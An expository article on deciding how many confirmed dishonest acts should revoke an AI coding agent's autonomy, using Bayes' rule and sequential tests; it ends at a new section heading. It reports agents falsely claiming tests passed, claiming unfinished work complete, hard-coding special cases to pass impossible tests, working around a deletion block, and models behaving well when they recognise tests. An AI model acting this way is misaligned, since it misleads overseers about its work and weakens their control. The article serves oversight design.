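# Deciding how many observed dishonest acts should revoke an AI agent's autonomy

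## What it means to revoke an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps and with little human approval of each step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and move data between systems. The deployer is whoever decides how much authority the agent has, either the developer of the underlying model or a customer who bought access to it. Sometimes a deployer catches an agent in a small deception and has to decide whether it may keep working on its own. The question is how many such acts should lead the deployer to revoke the agent's autonomy, and whether any fixed number is appropriate.

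In an invented but ordinary case, a software company gives a coding agent about 200 bug fixes a month. For each one, the agent edits the code, runs the test suite (automatic checks that the program still works), merges the change into the product and writes a short report, which an engineer reads the next morning. One month, engineers compared only 50 of the 200 reports with the command logs. In three of them, the agent had written that all tests passed, though the logs for those tasks contained no test run. Two of the three changes worked anyway, but the third broke the checkout page for an hour. Nobody knows how many of the 150 unchecked reports were false.

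The company could ignore the matter, since most of the fixes are good. It could add a line to the agent's instructions, or have a script compare every report with the log. It could require an engineer to approve each merge, or each command. It could give the work to a different model, or shut the agent down.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the record of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. A company that revoked an agent's autonomy after one inaccurate report would soon have no autonomous agents.

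### Autonomy, restriction and revocation

Autonomy is the range of actions an agent may take without a person approving them first. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also separates permission from justified authority. An agent may have the ability and credentials to do something even when the evidence no longer justifies letting it. On this view, authority should shrink when the evidence weakens and grow back when the evidence recovers.

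Engineers have long ranked machines by how autonomous they are. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, with the levels of driving automation as a later descendant. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For decisions about revocation, ranking levels by what needs approval is more practical, and two widely used coding products nearly do this already. The settings of Claude Code, described on Anthropic's *permission modes* page, and those of Codex, described on OpenAI's *Sandbox* page, can be combined into a scale of five levels.

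| Level | What the agent may do without a person's approval | Closest product settings |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing; it does not run | None |
| Ask first | Read files and propose changes | Claude Code's manual mode; Codex's read-only mode |
| Workspace | Edit files in its own project folder | Accept-edits mode; workspace-write mode |
| Checked | Most actions, unless a second AI model blocks them | Auto mode; automatic review of approval requests |
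| Full | Nearly everything | Bypass-permissions mode; full access |

Codex has separate controls for what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval, so a deployer can tighten one without changing the other. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions at the Checked level by default. Even before that, users were giving the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

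Restriction removes part of an agent's autonomy, while revocation removes all of it until someone decides to restore it. Revocation puts the agent at Ask first or Off, and at Ask first it may still be useful. The company in the example restricts the agent if it requires approval before each merge, and revokes the agent's autonomy if it requires approval before each command, even though the agent stays on.

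Some systems already tie these steps to a count. *AgentCap* (2026), a security design for agents, keeps a trust score that drops with every anomaly. At the default settings, an agent loses the right to write after the second consecutive anomaly, and after the third it loses all its rights and goes into an isolated environment. The threshold for isolation depends on the settings, and ranged from 1 to 10 anomalies across the 23 configurations tested. Claude Code has a fixed rule. After 3 blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and a person must approve the next action. Both rules count events that software classed as suspect, rather than dishonest acts.

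Revocation is also harder than switching the agent off. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that an agent's authority can persist after its process ends, in queued jobs, scheduled tasks and credentials it passed to other programs. If the coding agent scheduled a release for midnight, stopping the agent at eleven may not stop the release. Cancelling everything the agent touched is also a mistake, because some of that work may rest on someone else's valid authority. On the legal side, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats revocation as ending the agent's authority to act for its principal, and proposes narrowing that authority instead where ending it would cause a large loss.

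### Dishonest acts and honest errors

A dishonest act is a statement, omission or concealed action that misleads the people the agent works for. This includes breaking a commitment without telling them. Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) includes it, defining a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made so that the receiver will accept it as true. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves it out, on the ground that nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. The question of intent also makes broken commitments hard to classify. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) counts a promise as deceptive only if the model never meant to keep it.

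A deployer can mostly ignore whether the agent intended to deceive, because an engineer who relies on a false test report is misled either way. But the count must still exclude honest mistakes, and the most practical criterion is whether the agent had the contrary information in front of it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) singles out falsehoods of this kind, where the transcript alone establishes what the model knew. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests around the same idea. A tool returns a plain message that a file does not exist, and the judges check whether the agent then reports a successful download.

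An agent can falsely report "all tests passed" without meaning to deceive. It may have run a check and misread the result. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that cut a code checker's output down to a line saying it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean"; a later run found a formatting error. The agent may also have hallucinated, producing a plausible statement with no information behind it, for instance after losing the early part of a long session from its working context. It may have misread "check the tests" as a request to read through the test files. Or someone may have planted a line in the project for agents to read, stating that the tests have already passed, an attack known as prompt injection.

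Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists similar reasons for a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The remedy in every case is to block the action. When counting dishonest acts, however, the cause matters a great deal. An agent that misreads test output needs better checks, but its reports still reflect what it believed. An agent that reports tests it knows it never ran makes all its reports less trustworthy, including the 150 that nobody checked. A planted instruction mostly shows a gap in the company's control over what the agent reads. Counting one of each as "three strikes" would therefore mean very little.

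The log is the first place to look, since it contains the commands the agent ran and the text it received. The direction of the errors helps too. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Random carelessness would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. (The pattern still doesn't establish intent, because training that rewards finished work could have the same effect.)

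Rerunning the task with one thing changed is slower but can settle more. If the false report disappears once the instruction reads "run the suite and paste the output", the agent probably misread the original. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend such reruns for the harder problem of distinguishing a fixed habit from an act chosen for its effect on what someone believes. An opossum that plays dead deceives only by habit. A coding agent that ends every report with "all tests passed" may be doing the same, but one that does so only when told that nobody reads the logs is more worrying. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make this distinction with confidence for current models.

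Logs can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave a small model coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other. A label based only on the agent's actions marked nine runs as false claims of completion, but in all nine the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. In a later experiment with larger models, the agents got past impossible tests by writing special cases into their code. When asked for a final report, they disclosed the special case in all 55 runs. When no report was requested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of 52 runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Whether that omission is dishonest depends on whether the agent had a duty to report, so the deployer should specify that duty beforehand.

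The cause of an agent's inaccurate report often stays unknown. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something a coding agent had done. About 38% involved a broken constraint, 27% a misread intention, 23% an inaccurate report of the agent's own work and 18% faulty code, with some overlap. Nearly half of the inaccurate reports had no cause that could be identified from the log, so a deployer who classifies every one of those as a lie or a mistake is partly guessing.

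### Flags and confirmed acts

A flag is a monitor's report of a suspected dishonest act, and the monitor may be a person, a script or another AI model. The act is confirmed if an investigation upholds the flag. The share of flags that are upheld varies widely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, review upheld 13 of 15 flags for overclaiming. The detector that Yang and colleagues built was right about 91% of the claims it flagged and caught 87% of all unfaithful claims. Tang and colleagues' first pass produced 29,896 episodes, and a second pass kept only 53.9% of them. The first-pass model had sometimes flagged behaviour that no developer minded, and sometimes flagged the agent when the relevant files or commands were missing from the log.

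That last failure could easily occur in the running example. If some tests run on a separate build server, the command log will not contain them, and the three flags may represent one dishonest act or none. An admission by the agent does not always settle the question either. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and for 56 of these the records were not enough to establish the true state of the work.

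### What loses its autonomy

The unit of revocation is the thing that loses its autonomy, which can be one session, one deployment, one model version, or every model from a developer. The unit is obvious for a human employee, but an agent may run as hundreds of simultaneous copies with the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves). A false report in one session is therefore evidence about every copy, including copies at other companies. If the weights caused the false report, replacing that session with a new one changes almost nothing.

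The cause of a dishonest act may lie outside the model. Suppose the company's standing instructions require every report to end with a test result. That requirement could lead many different models to report false results, and the fix would be to rewrite it. Xu and colleagues ran each of their tasks twice, once neutrally and once with an added threat, reward, gap in checking or conflict of goals. On long tasks, the deception rate of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol rose from 1.5% in the neutral condition to 47.81% in the other, though the model's weights were the same in both. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of a breakdown in a session was 0.519 if the previous session in the same project had one, and 0.336 if it didn't. Breakdowns cluster by project, but these figures don't show whether a bad agent or a confusing codebase is the cause.

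Revoking the autonomy of every model from one developer seems too broad, because in Ghosh's data three Anthropic models of the same generation cheated on 21.7%, 2.8% and 1.7% of the impossible tasks. Revocation can also cover less than a whole deployment. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust to individual skills, so a sales agent may qualify leads alone while a person supervises its contract negotiations. Software may lower a skill's trust level, but only a human may raise it. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be removing its permission to merge code while still letting it edit.

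Whoever chooses the unit also needs to see enough of it, but neither the company nor the developer has a full count of the dishonest acts. The company sees three acts in one deployment. The developer serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' software into sessions.

### Two errors and the price of waiting

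An agent is acceptable if the deployer would leave its authority unchanged even knowing how often and in what ways it acts dishonestly, so it need not be perfectly honest. A false alarm means revoking or restricting the autonomy of an acceptable agent, and a miss means leaving an unacceptable agent's autonomy in place. In the example, a false alarm means engineers have to take back 200 bug fixes a month or spend all day approving the agent's commands. A miss means false test reports continue until one hides a more serious fault than a broken checkout page.

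Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic measured this for the automatic check in Claude Code, which judges single actions, not whole agents. Adding a second, more careful stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The consequences of a false alarm matter as much as its frequency. Anthropic lets the agent try another route after a block, so a wrong block means one retry. If every block ended the session, even the 0.4% rate would be a serious problem on long tasks.

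The deployer can also delay or revisit the decision. After the first false report, the company can act immediately or wait for more evidence and risk further bad acts in the meantime. It can reduce that risk by requiring approval for merges while it investigates, and it can shorten the wait by checking all 200 reports. After revocation, the agent gives little further evidence of how it would behave alone, so a mistaken revocation can go uncorrected for a long time. If the company wrongly leaves the agent autonomous, the next bad act tends to reveal the mistake.

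Deciding how many dishonest acts should revoke an agent's autonomy requires three quantities. The first is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often an unacceptable agent would commit such an act than an acceptable one. The second is how often acts are observed, which depends on both the agent and how its work is checked. Three false reports among 50 picked at random are much stronger evidence against the agent than three among 50 that engineers opened because something already looked wrong. The third is the harm from each possible error, either restricting an acceptable agent or leaving an unacceptable one autonomous. A company that can undo any merge in a minute might reasonably let the agent keep merging while it investigates all three reports, but if the agent merges payment code, one confirmed act could be enough to revoke that permission.

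## How much one dishonest act should change a deployer's belief

A false test report may come from an agent that often misleads people or from an acceptable agent that very rarely does. How much the report should change the deployer's belief depends on how common each kind of agent is and how often each kind submits such a report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines these frequencies.

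### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 1% probability that an agent is unacceptable means odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the software company is worried that it has deployed a persistent deceiver, an agent that tends to mislead people across many tasks. Before seeing any false reports, it gives this a probability of 1%, called the prior. It assumes that a persistent deceiver submits a dishonest report on 1 task in 100, and an acceptable agent on 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 10. One confirmed act moves the odds from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. A second act raises the probability to 50%, and a third to 91%.

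An agent caught in one lie has only a 9% chance of being a persistent deceiver because acceptable agents far outnumber deceivers. Suppose 10,000 agents each do one task, and 100 of them are persistent deceivers. About one deceiver submits a dishonest report, and so do about ten of the 9,900 acceptable agents, so only about one in eleven of the agents caught is a deceiver.

Each honest report is also evidence, but weak evidence. An acceptable agent reports honestly on 99.9% of tasks and a deceiver on 99%, a likelihood ratio of 0.991, so about 254 honest reports are needed to offset one dishonest report. The 47 accurate reports in the company's sample of 50 lower its belief that the agent is a deceiver only from 91% to 87%.

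Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the company has listed, and neither fits this sample well. Even the supposed deceiver would submit three or more dishonest reports in 50 only about 1.4% of the time. Before acting on the 87% figure, the company should consider other explanations, such as that the tests ran on a separate build server.

An act can have a likelihood ratio of 10 only if acceptable agents commit it at most 10% of the time. If acceptable agents submit reports with false or unsupported claims 37.24% of the time, the rate that Yang and colleagues found, the ratio for such a report can't exceed 1/0.3724, or about 2.7, because unacceptable agents can submit them at most 100% of the time. The ratio could be much higher for reporting a test run that the agent knows never happened, but only if acceptable agents seldom do this.

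### How the stakes set the number

Let p be the probability that the agent is unacceptable. If the company revokes its autonomy, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it leaves the agent alone, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C(miss). Revocation is cheaper when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

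Both costs are in the future and continue until the company notices and corrects its mistake. Whatever the company decides, it can't recover the hour of sales it lost to the broken checkout page, though that loss suggests what the next fault might cost.

With a 1% prior and a likelihood ratio of 10, the number of acts that justifies revocation depends on the stakes as follows.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Revoke when the probability exceeds | Confirmed acts needed |
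|---|---|---|
| More than 99 times | Less than 1% | None; the agent should not have had autonomy |
| 49 times | 2% | One |
| 9 times | 10% | Two |
| One ninth | 90% | Three |

For the same agent and the same evidence, the number of dishonest acts that should trigger revocation depends on how much a miss would cost. Suppose a wrong revocation costs the company $20,000 in engineers' time. For merging payment code, where a miss might cost $980,000, one confirmed act is enough. For ordinary product code, where a miss might cost $180,000, the company should wait for a second act, because the 9% probability after one act is just below the 10% threshold. For an internal prototype, where a miss might cost about $2,200, it should wait for a third.

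The company can also restrict the agent, which changes the thresholds. Suppose that requiring approval for merges is a tenth as bad as a false alarm if the agent is acceptable, and prevents 80% of the harm if it isn't. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the company minimizes its expected loss by leaving the agent alone when the probability that it is unacceptable is below about 1.4%, restricting it between 1.4% and 33%, and revoking its autonomy above 33%. The company would then restrict the agent after the first confirmed act and revoke its autonomy after the second.

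### When the flag may be wrong

So far each act has been a confirmed one. A monitor's flag is weaker evidence, because some flags are false. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of dishonest reports (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.4% of honest ones. With the same true rates as before, it flags

- a persistent deceiver on 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.99 = 1.196% of tasks
- an acceptable agent on 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.999 = 0.480% of tasks

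The likelihood ratio of a flag is the first figure divided by the second, or about 2.5, compared with 10 for a confirmed act. One flag raises the company's belief from 1% to about 2.5%. Three flags raise it to 13.5%, while three confirmed acts raise it to 91%. Five flags are needed to reach roughly 50%, the same level as two confirmed acts.

Nearly all of this loss comes from false flags. If the monitor still missed a fifth of dishonest reports but never flagged an honest one, the likelihood ratio would return to 10, because the misses would reduce flags against both kinds of agent by the same proportion. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.4% to 0.04% would raise the ratio to 7. The 0.4% rate is four times the rate at which an acceptable agent is dishonest, so about five in six flags against such an agent are false.

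Investigating a flag is therefore very useful. If the investigation is reliable, upholding the flag raises its ratio from 2.5 to 10, and dismissing it lowers the ratio to almost exactly 1, which is no evidence either way. In the running example, investigating may take an engineer only a few minutes with the build server's logs.

### Ten flags from ten copies

Suppose the company gives ten copies of the agent the same prompt, and the monitor flags all ten reports. If the flags were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, they would raise the company's belief from 1% to 99%. But they may not be independent, because one confusing instruction may have misled every copy, or the monitor may have misread every report in the same way.

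Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective number of observations:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of observations and r is the average correlation between pairs of them, from 0 for unrelated observations to 1 for duplicates. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. If each observation has variance v, their sum has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, where the second term comes from the correlations. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. An average of n independent observations has variance v/n, so the two variances are equal when n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r).

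For ten flags with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.8. More copies would barely help, since it can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. As a rough correction, the company can multiply by 2.5 about 1.8 times instead of ten, which raises its belief to about 5%, not 99%. (This is only approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average. An exact answer would require knowing how often each kind of agent produces a batch of ten flags.)

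A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI monitors, judging by studies of AI models that grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

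Monitors bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. For an independent second opinion on a flag, a deployer might do better with a script that reads the log, or with a person, than with another frontier model.

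These studies measured errors in judging, not dishonesty by copies of an agent. For dishonesty, the right discount depends on what the deployer is deciding. A deployer deciding whether to revoke the autonomy of a whole model version is looking for a tendency in the weights, so it should not discount dishonest acts for coming from copies that share those weights. It should discount them for the other things the copies share, such as the prompt, the codebase and the monitor. Ten confirmed acts in ten unrelated projects would be very strong evidence against the model. Tang and colleagues' finding that breakdowns cluster by project implies a correlation of roughly 0.18 between consecutive sessions. If every pair of sessions in a project were that closely correlated, ten sessions would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones.

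### Severity, intent and concealment

One of the agent's three false reports let through a fault that broke the checkout page. The deployer learns little more about the agent from that report than from the other two, because whether the skipped tests would have caught anything was mostly luck. Severity should mainly affect the deployer's estimate of the harm from leaving an unacceptable agent autonomous. It affects the likelihood ratio only if acceptable agents are more careful when the stakes are high. In that case, a false report about payment code is stronger evidence that the agent is unacceptable than one about the colour of a button.

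Signs of intent and concealment affect the ratio because honest mistakes seldom produce them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected incidents from public sources, has a separate category for systems that take several steps towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions or company policy. In one incident, an AI system recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and deleted them another way. A misread instruction could explain an unwanted deletion, but it hardly explains working around a known block. Overeagerness could explain the workaround, so the incident doesn't prove intent to deceive.

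To measure how much concealment should count, the deployer estimates how often each kind of agent conceals a dishonest act after committing it. Suppose persistent deceivers alter the log in half of such cases, and acceptable agents in 1 in 50. An altered log then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 25, from 10 to 250, and a single act raises the company's belief that the agent is a persistent deceiver from 1% to 72%. If the company checks the log and finds it intact, the ratio falls to about 5, and its belief rises to only 5%. A deployer that counts concealment against an agent therefore also has to count an intact log in the agent's favor. If an altered log is the only evidence of both concealment and intent, the deployer should count it only once.

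Deployers who prefer adding to multiplying can convert each ratio to points by taking its base-10 logarithm. A confirmed act with a ratio of 10 is then worth 1 point, an unconfirmed flag is worth 0.4, and a confirmed act with an altered log is worth 2.4. Starting from a 1% prior, 2 points bring the probability to about 50%. Simply counting acts gives each one 1 point, which is accurate only when the acts are independent and equally strong evidence.

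### Greenblatt's estimates of scheming

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attempted this kind of reasoning for a much larger question in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025). An AI is scheming if it seeks power and plots against its developers, for instance by pretending during training to share their aims. Greenblatt estimated a probability of about 25% that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete would be scheming. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gave the same figure for a similar case, goal-directed AIs that are trained by standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

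Greenblatt's essay separates two kinds of evidence. The first is how developers build the system, including how much goal-directed reasoning it can do out of sight and where its abilities come from. The second is what people observe, such as AIs caught behaving badly and experiments with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. If scheming is a big problem, Greenblatt estimates a 55% chance that "smoking guns" will turn up before AI is very powerful.

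Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much a clean record should lower the probability of scheming. If AIs that aren't scheming never produce a smoking gun, and the 45% chance of finding none applies to any AI that is scheming, then finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 and lowers the probability from 25% to about 13%. Likewise, the coding agent's clean reports are reassuring only to the extent that the company would have caught false ones.

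Estimates have fallen since then. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post from late 2025, puts the probability of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Its author guessed that their estimate in 2022 would have been about 25%. The main reason for the drop was that models such as DeepSeek's R1 could reason at length and knew a lot about AI training, yet their written reasoning showed no scheming in ordinary training environments. The change amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, so the author treated all this evidence as roughly halving the odds. One reader replied that an OpenAI model did reason at length about how to obtain reward, though in tests that invited such behaviour.

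By 2026 Greenblatt had also lowered the estimate for AIs that arrive before AI research is fully automated, mostly because progress was coming from existing methods rather than from designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Greenblatt recalled that in 2024 the figure for models at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have been about 2%. The 25% always referred to more powerful future systems, so it isn't a suitable prior for a company's coding agent.

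In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt describes how Claude Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had completed the full instructions, the model usually admitted at once that it hadn't. The admission suggests that the model may have had information contradicting its claim when it made it, which makes an honest mistake less likely. But it is also evidence against a determined effort to hide the omission, because a model making that effort would have had reason to deny it. Greenblatt did not think the behaviour came from coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. Acts this common among models that aren't scheming are weak evidence that a model is scheming, although they may be enough to make an agent unacceptable for a particular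 job.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, from the summer of 2026, Greenblatt recalled expecting, after some early 2025 models cheated blatantly, that bad behaviour would become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. This roughly happened, until a recent rise in bad behaviour that Greenblatt had not predicted. The interviewer, Patel, pointed out that models' scores on alignment tests had improved, and asked how anyone could prove the worry wrong if good results didn't count against it. Greenblatt replied that they do count, but that models probably recognise most of these tests as tests. A scheming model that recognised a test would also behave well on it, so a good score has a likelihood ratio only slightly below 1. Patel's question still has some force, because a deployer that explains away every good result has no way to find out that it was wrong.

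### If the numbers are guesses

The company had no data behind its 1% prior or its likelihood ratio of 10, and the number of acts needed to justify revocation depends heavily on both. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the company should revoke the agent's autonomy once the probability passes 50%. With a ratio of 10, that takes one act if the prior is 10%, two if it is 1%, and three if it is 0.1%. With a ratio of 3, it takes five acts if the prior is 1% and seven if it is 0.1%. A critic could reasonably say that a range of one to seven acts gives the company little guidance, and that it might as well adopt a three-strikes rule.

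But three strikes depends on the same guesses, left unstated. With a 1% prior and a ratio of 10, waiting for the third act is right only if a miss does less harm than a false alarm. Few companies would say that about an agent that can break their checkout page. With a 0.1% prior, the same rule is right if a miss does between one and ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which is far more plausible. So a company can defend three strikes only by arguing that deceivers are very rare or that their acts do little harm, which others can then check.

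A fixed count has one advantage. After the third false report, a manager who depends on the agent can always find a reason to think the prior should have been lower, and a rule written in advance leaves less room for that. The company can get the same protection by writing down its prior, ratios and costs before anything goes wrong, and working out how many confirmed dishonest acts would revoke each permission. For the agent in the example, that would be one for merging payment code and two for merging anything else. The company can then replace its guesses as data comes in, starting with the 150 unchecked reports.

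## Statistical rules for evidence that arrives one task at a time

If the software company compares every report with the log, it gets new evidence about 200 times a month, and after each task it can revoke the agent's autonomy or wait. These repeated decisions change how much a given count proves. Three dishonest acts in one planned inspection of 50 reports are strong evidence against an agent, but three over an unlimited period are almost no evidence, because even a very honest agent will eventually commit three.

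### Why checking after every task inflates false alarms

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone looks at the data once, at a time fixed in advance. At the usual 5% level, that look has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm, because a tester who stops at the first significant result won't see whether it would have faded with more data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a paper on when to end medical trials, puts the overall false-alarm rate at 14% after 5 looks, 25% after 20, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. If the looks were independent, the rate after 100 would be 99%, but they share most of their data. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain.

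*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the same problem in simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents from 100 up to 2,500, found an effect in about 35% of the simulations. A test designed for repeated looks did so in fewer than 5%. People who check results repeatedly aren't necessarily trying to cheat. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

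A lifetime limit of three dishonest acts has a similar flaw. Suppose an acceptable agent commits one dishonest act per 1,000 tasks and does 200 tasks a month. It has a 43% chance of reaching its third act within a year, and an 86% chance within two years. A company with this rule would eventually revoke every acceptable agent's autonomy.

Bayes' rule is safer here. Ramdas and colleagues note that planned peeking does no harm if the prior is what the company really believed beforehand, though default priors chosen for convenience can make it harmful again. But the resulting probability doesn't directly measure how often the company's policy will revoke autonomy from acceptable agents. To limit that rate, the company needs a rule designed for continuous checking.

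### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A sequential test is updated after each observation and stops when the evidence crosses a boundary. The classic one comes from Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), explains that the tester first chooses what risk of each wrong decision to accept, then accumulates cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

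The company therefore starts by choosing four numbers. It regards 1 dishonest act per 1,000 tasks as acceptable and 1 per 100 as unacceptable. It will accept a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. After every checked task, it adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total that starts at zero:

- a dishonest act adds ln(0.01 / 0.001) = 2.303
- a clean task adds ln(0.99 / 0.999) = −0.00905

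The total has two boundaries:

- revoke when it reaches ln((1 − 0.05) / 0.01) = ln 95 = 4.554
- clear the agent when it falls to ln(0.05 / (1 − 0.01)) = −2.986

Between them, the company checks another task.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (MIT lecture notes, 2003) proves that the upper boundary limits false alarms. Every history that ends at or above that boundary is at least 95 times as probable for an unacceptable agent as for an acceptable one. The probabilities of all these histories add up to at most 100% for the unacceptable agent, so they add up to at most 1/95, or 1.05%, for the acceptable one. The same argument in reverse limits misses to 5.05%.

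Both figures are slightly above what the company asked for, because Wald's boundaries are approximations. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that these boundaries guarantee that the two error rates together stay within the intended total, here 6%, but not that each stays within its own limit. To guarantee both limits, the company can move the boundaries to ln(1/0.01) = 4.605 and ln 0.05 = −2.996.

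The approximation does no harm in this example. The total can cross the upper boundary only on a jump of 2.303, so it usually lands well above the boundary, and the evidence is then stronger than the rule requires. The actual false-alarm rate is slightly under 0.5%.

### How many acts the test requires

The boundaries translate directly into counts.

| Confirmed acts so far | Revoke if clean tasks number at most | Clear the agent when clean tasks reach |
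|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 330 |
| 1 | Never | 585 |
| 2 | 5 | 839 |
| 3 | 260 | 1,094 |
| 4 | 514 | 1,348 |

Two acts are enough only if they come almost at once. Three are enough within the first 263 tasks, and four within the first 518. Written as a formula, the rule is to revoke when

acts ≥ 1.97 + 0.0039 × tasks checked

so the number of acts required starts at about two and rises by one for every 255 tasks. The boundary for clearing the agent has the same slope, and lecture notes from Government Arts College, Coimbatore, draw the pair as parallel lines on a chart of defects against observations. The test's answer to "how many dishonest acts?" is therefore a line in acts and tasks. A single number can be right only for a stated number of tasks.

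With three false reports in the company's sample of 50, the total is 3 × 2.303 − 47 × 0.00905 = 6.48, well above the boundary. Under the test, the company would revoke the agent's autonomy, provided that an investigation confirms all three acts and the engineers picked the 50 reports at random. The 150 unchecked reports add nothing to the total, and counting them as clean would be a mistake.

According to a theorem in the MIT notes, no other test with error rates as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average, whichever kind of agent is being tested. The notes also give a formula for the average number of observations: the expected total at the end divided by the average change per observation. In the example, an unacceptable agent's total rises by an average of 0.0141 per task, and the test takes an average of about 360 tasks to reach a decision. For an acceptable agent it takes about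 440. A test with a fixed sample and the same error limits would need about 775 tasks, with revocation at the fourth dishonest act, and would leave an unacceptable agent at work until the sample was complete.

If the test reached its 1% limit on false alarms, about half of the company's revocations would be wrong, because its prior is that only 1% of agents are unacceptable. The company can instead derive the boundary from its costs. With the same prior, its 10% threshold for ordinary product code requires a combined likelihood ratio of 11, or a log-likelihood total of 2.398. Two dishonest acts would then be enough for revocation, even with as many as 243 clean tasks among them.

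The test takes longer to reach a decision if it counts unconfirmed flags. With the monitor described earlier, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 instead of 10, so it adds only 0.914 to the total, while a task without a flag subtracts 0.0072. The total reaches 4.554 after five flags with at most two unflagged tasks among them, or six flags with at most 128. An unacceptable agent would do about 1,200 tasks before the test reached a decision, which is six months of work at the company's pace. If engineers investigate each flag and enter only confirmed acts, the number of tasks is much closer to the 360 above.

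### When the agent can change

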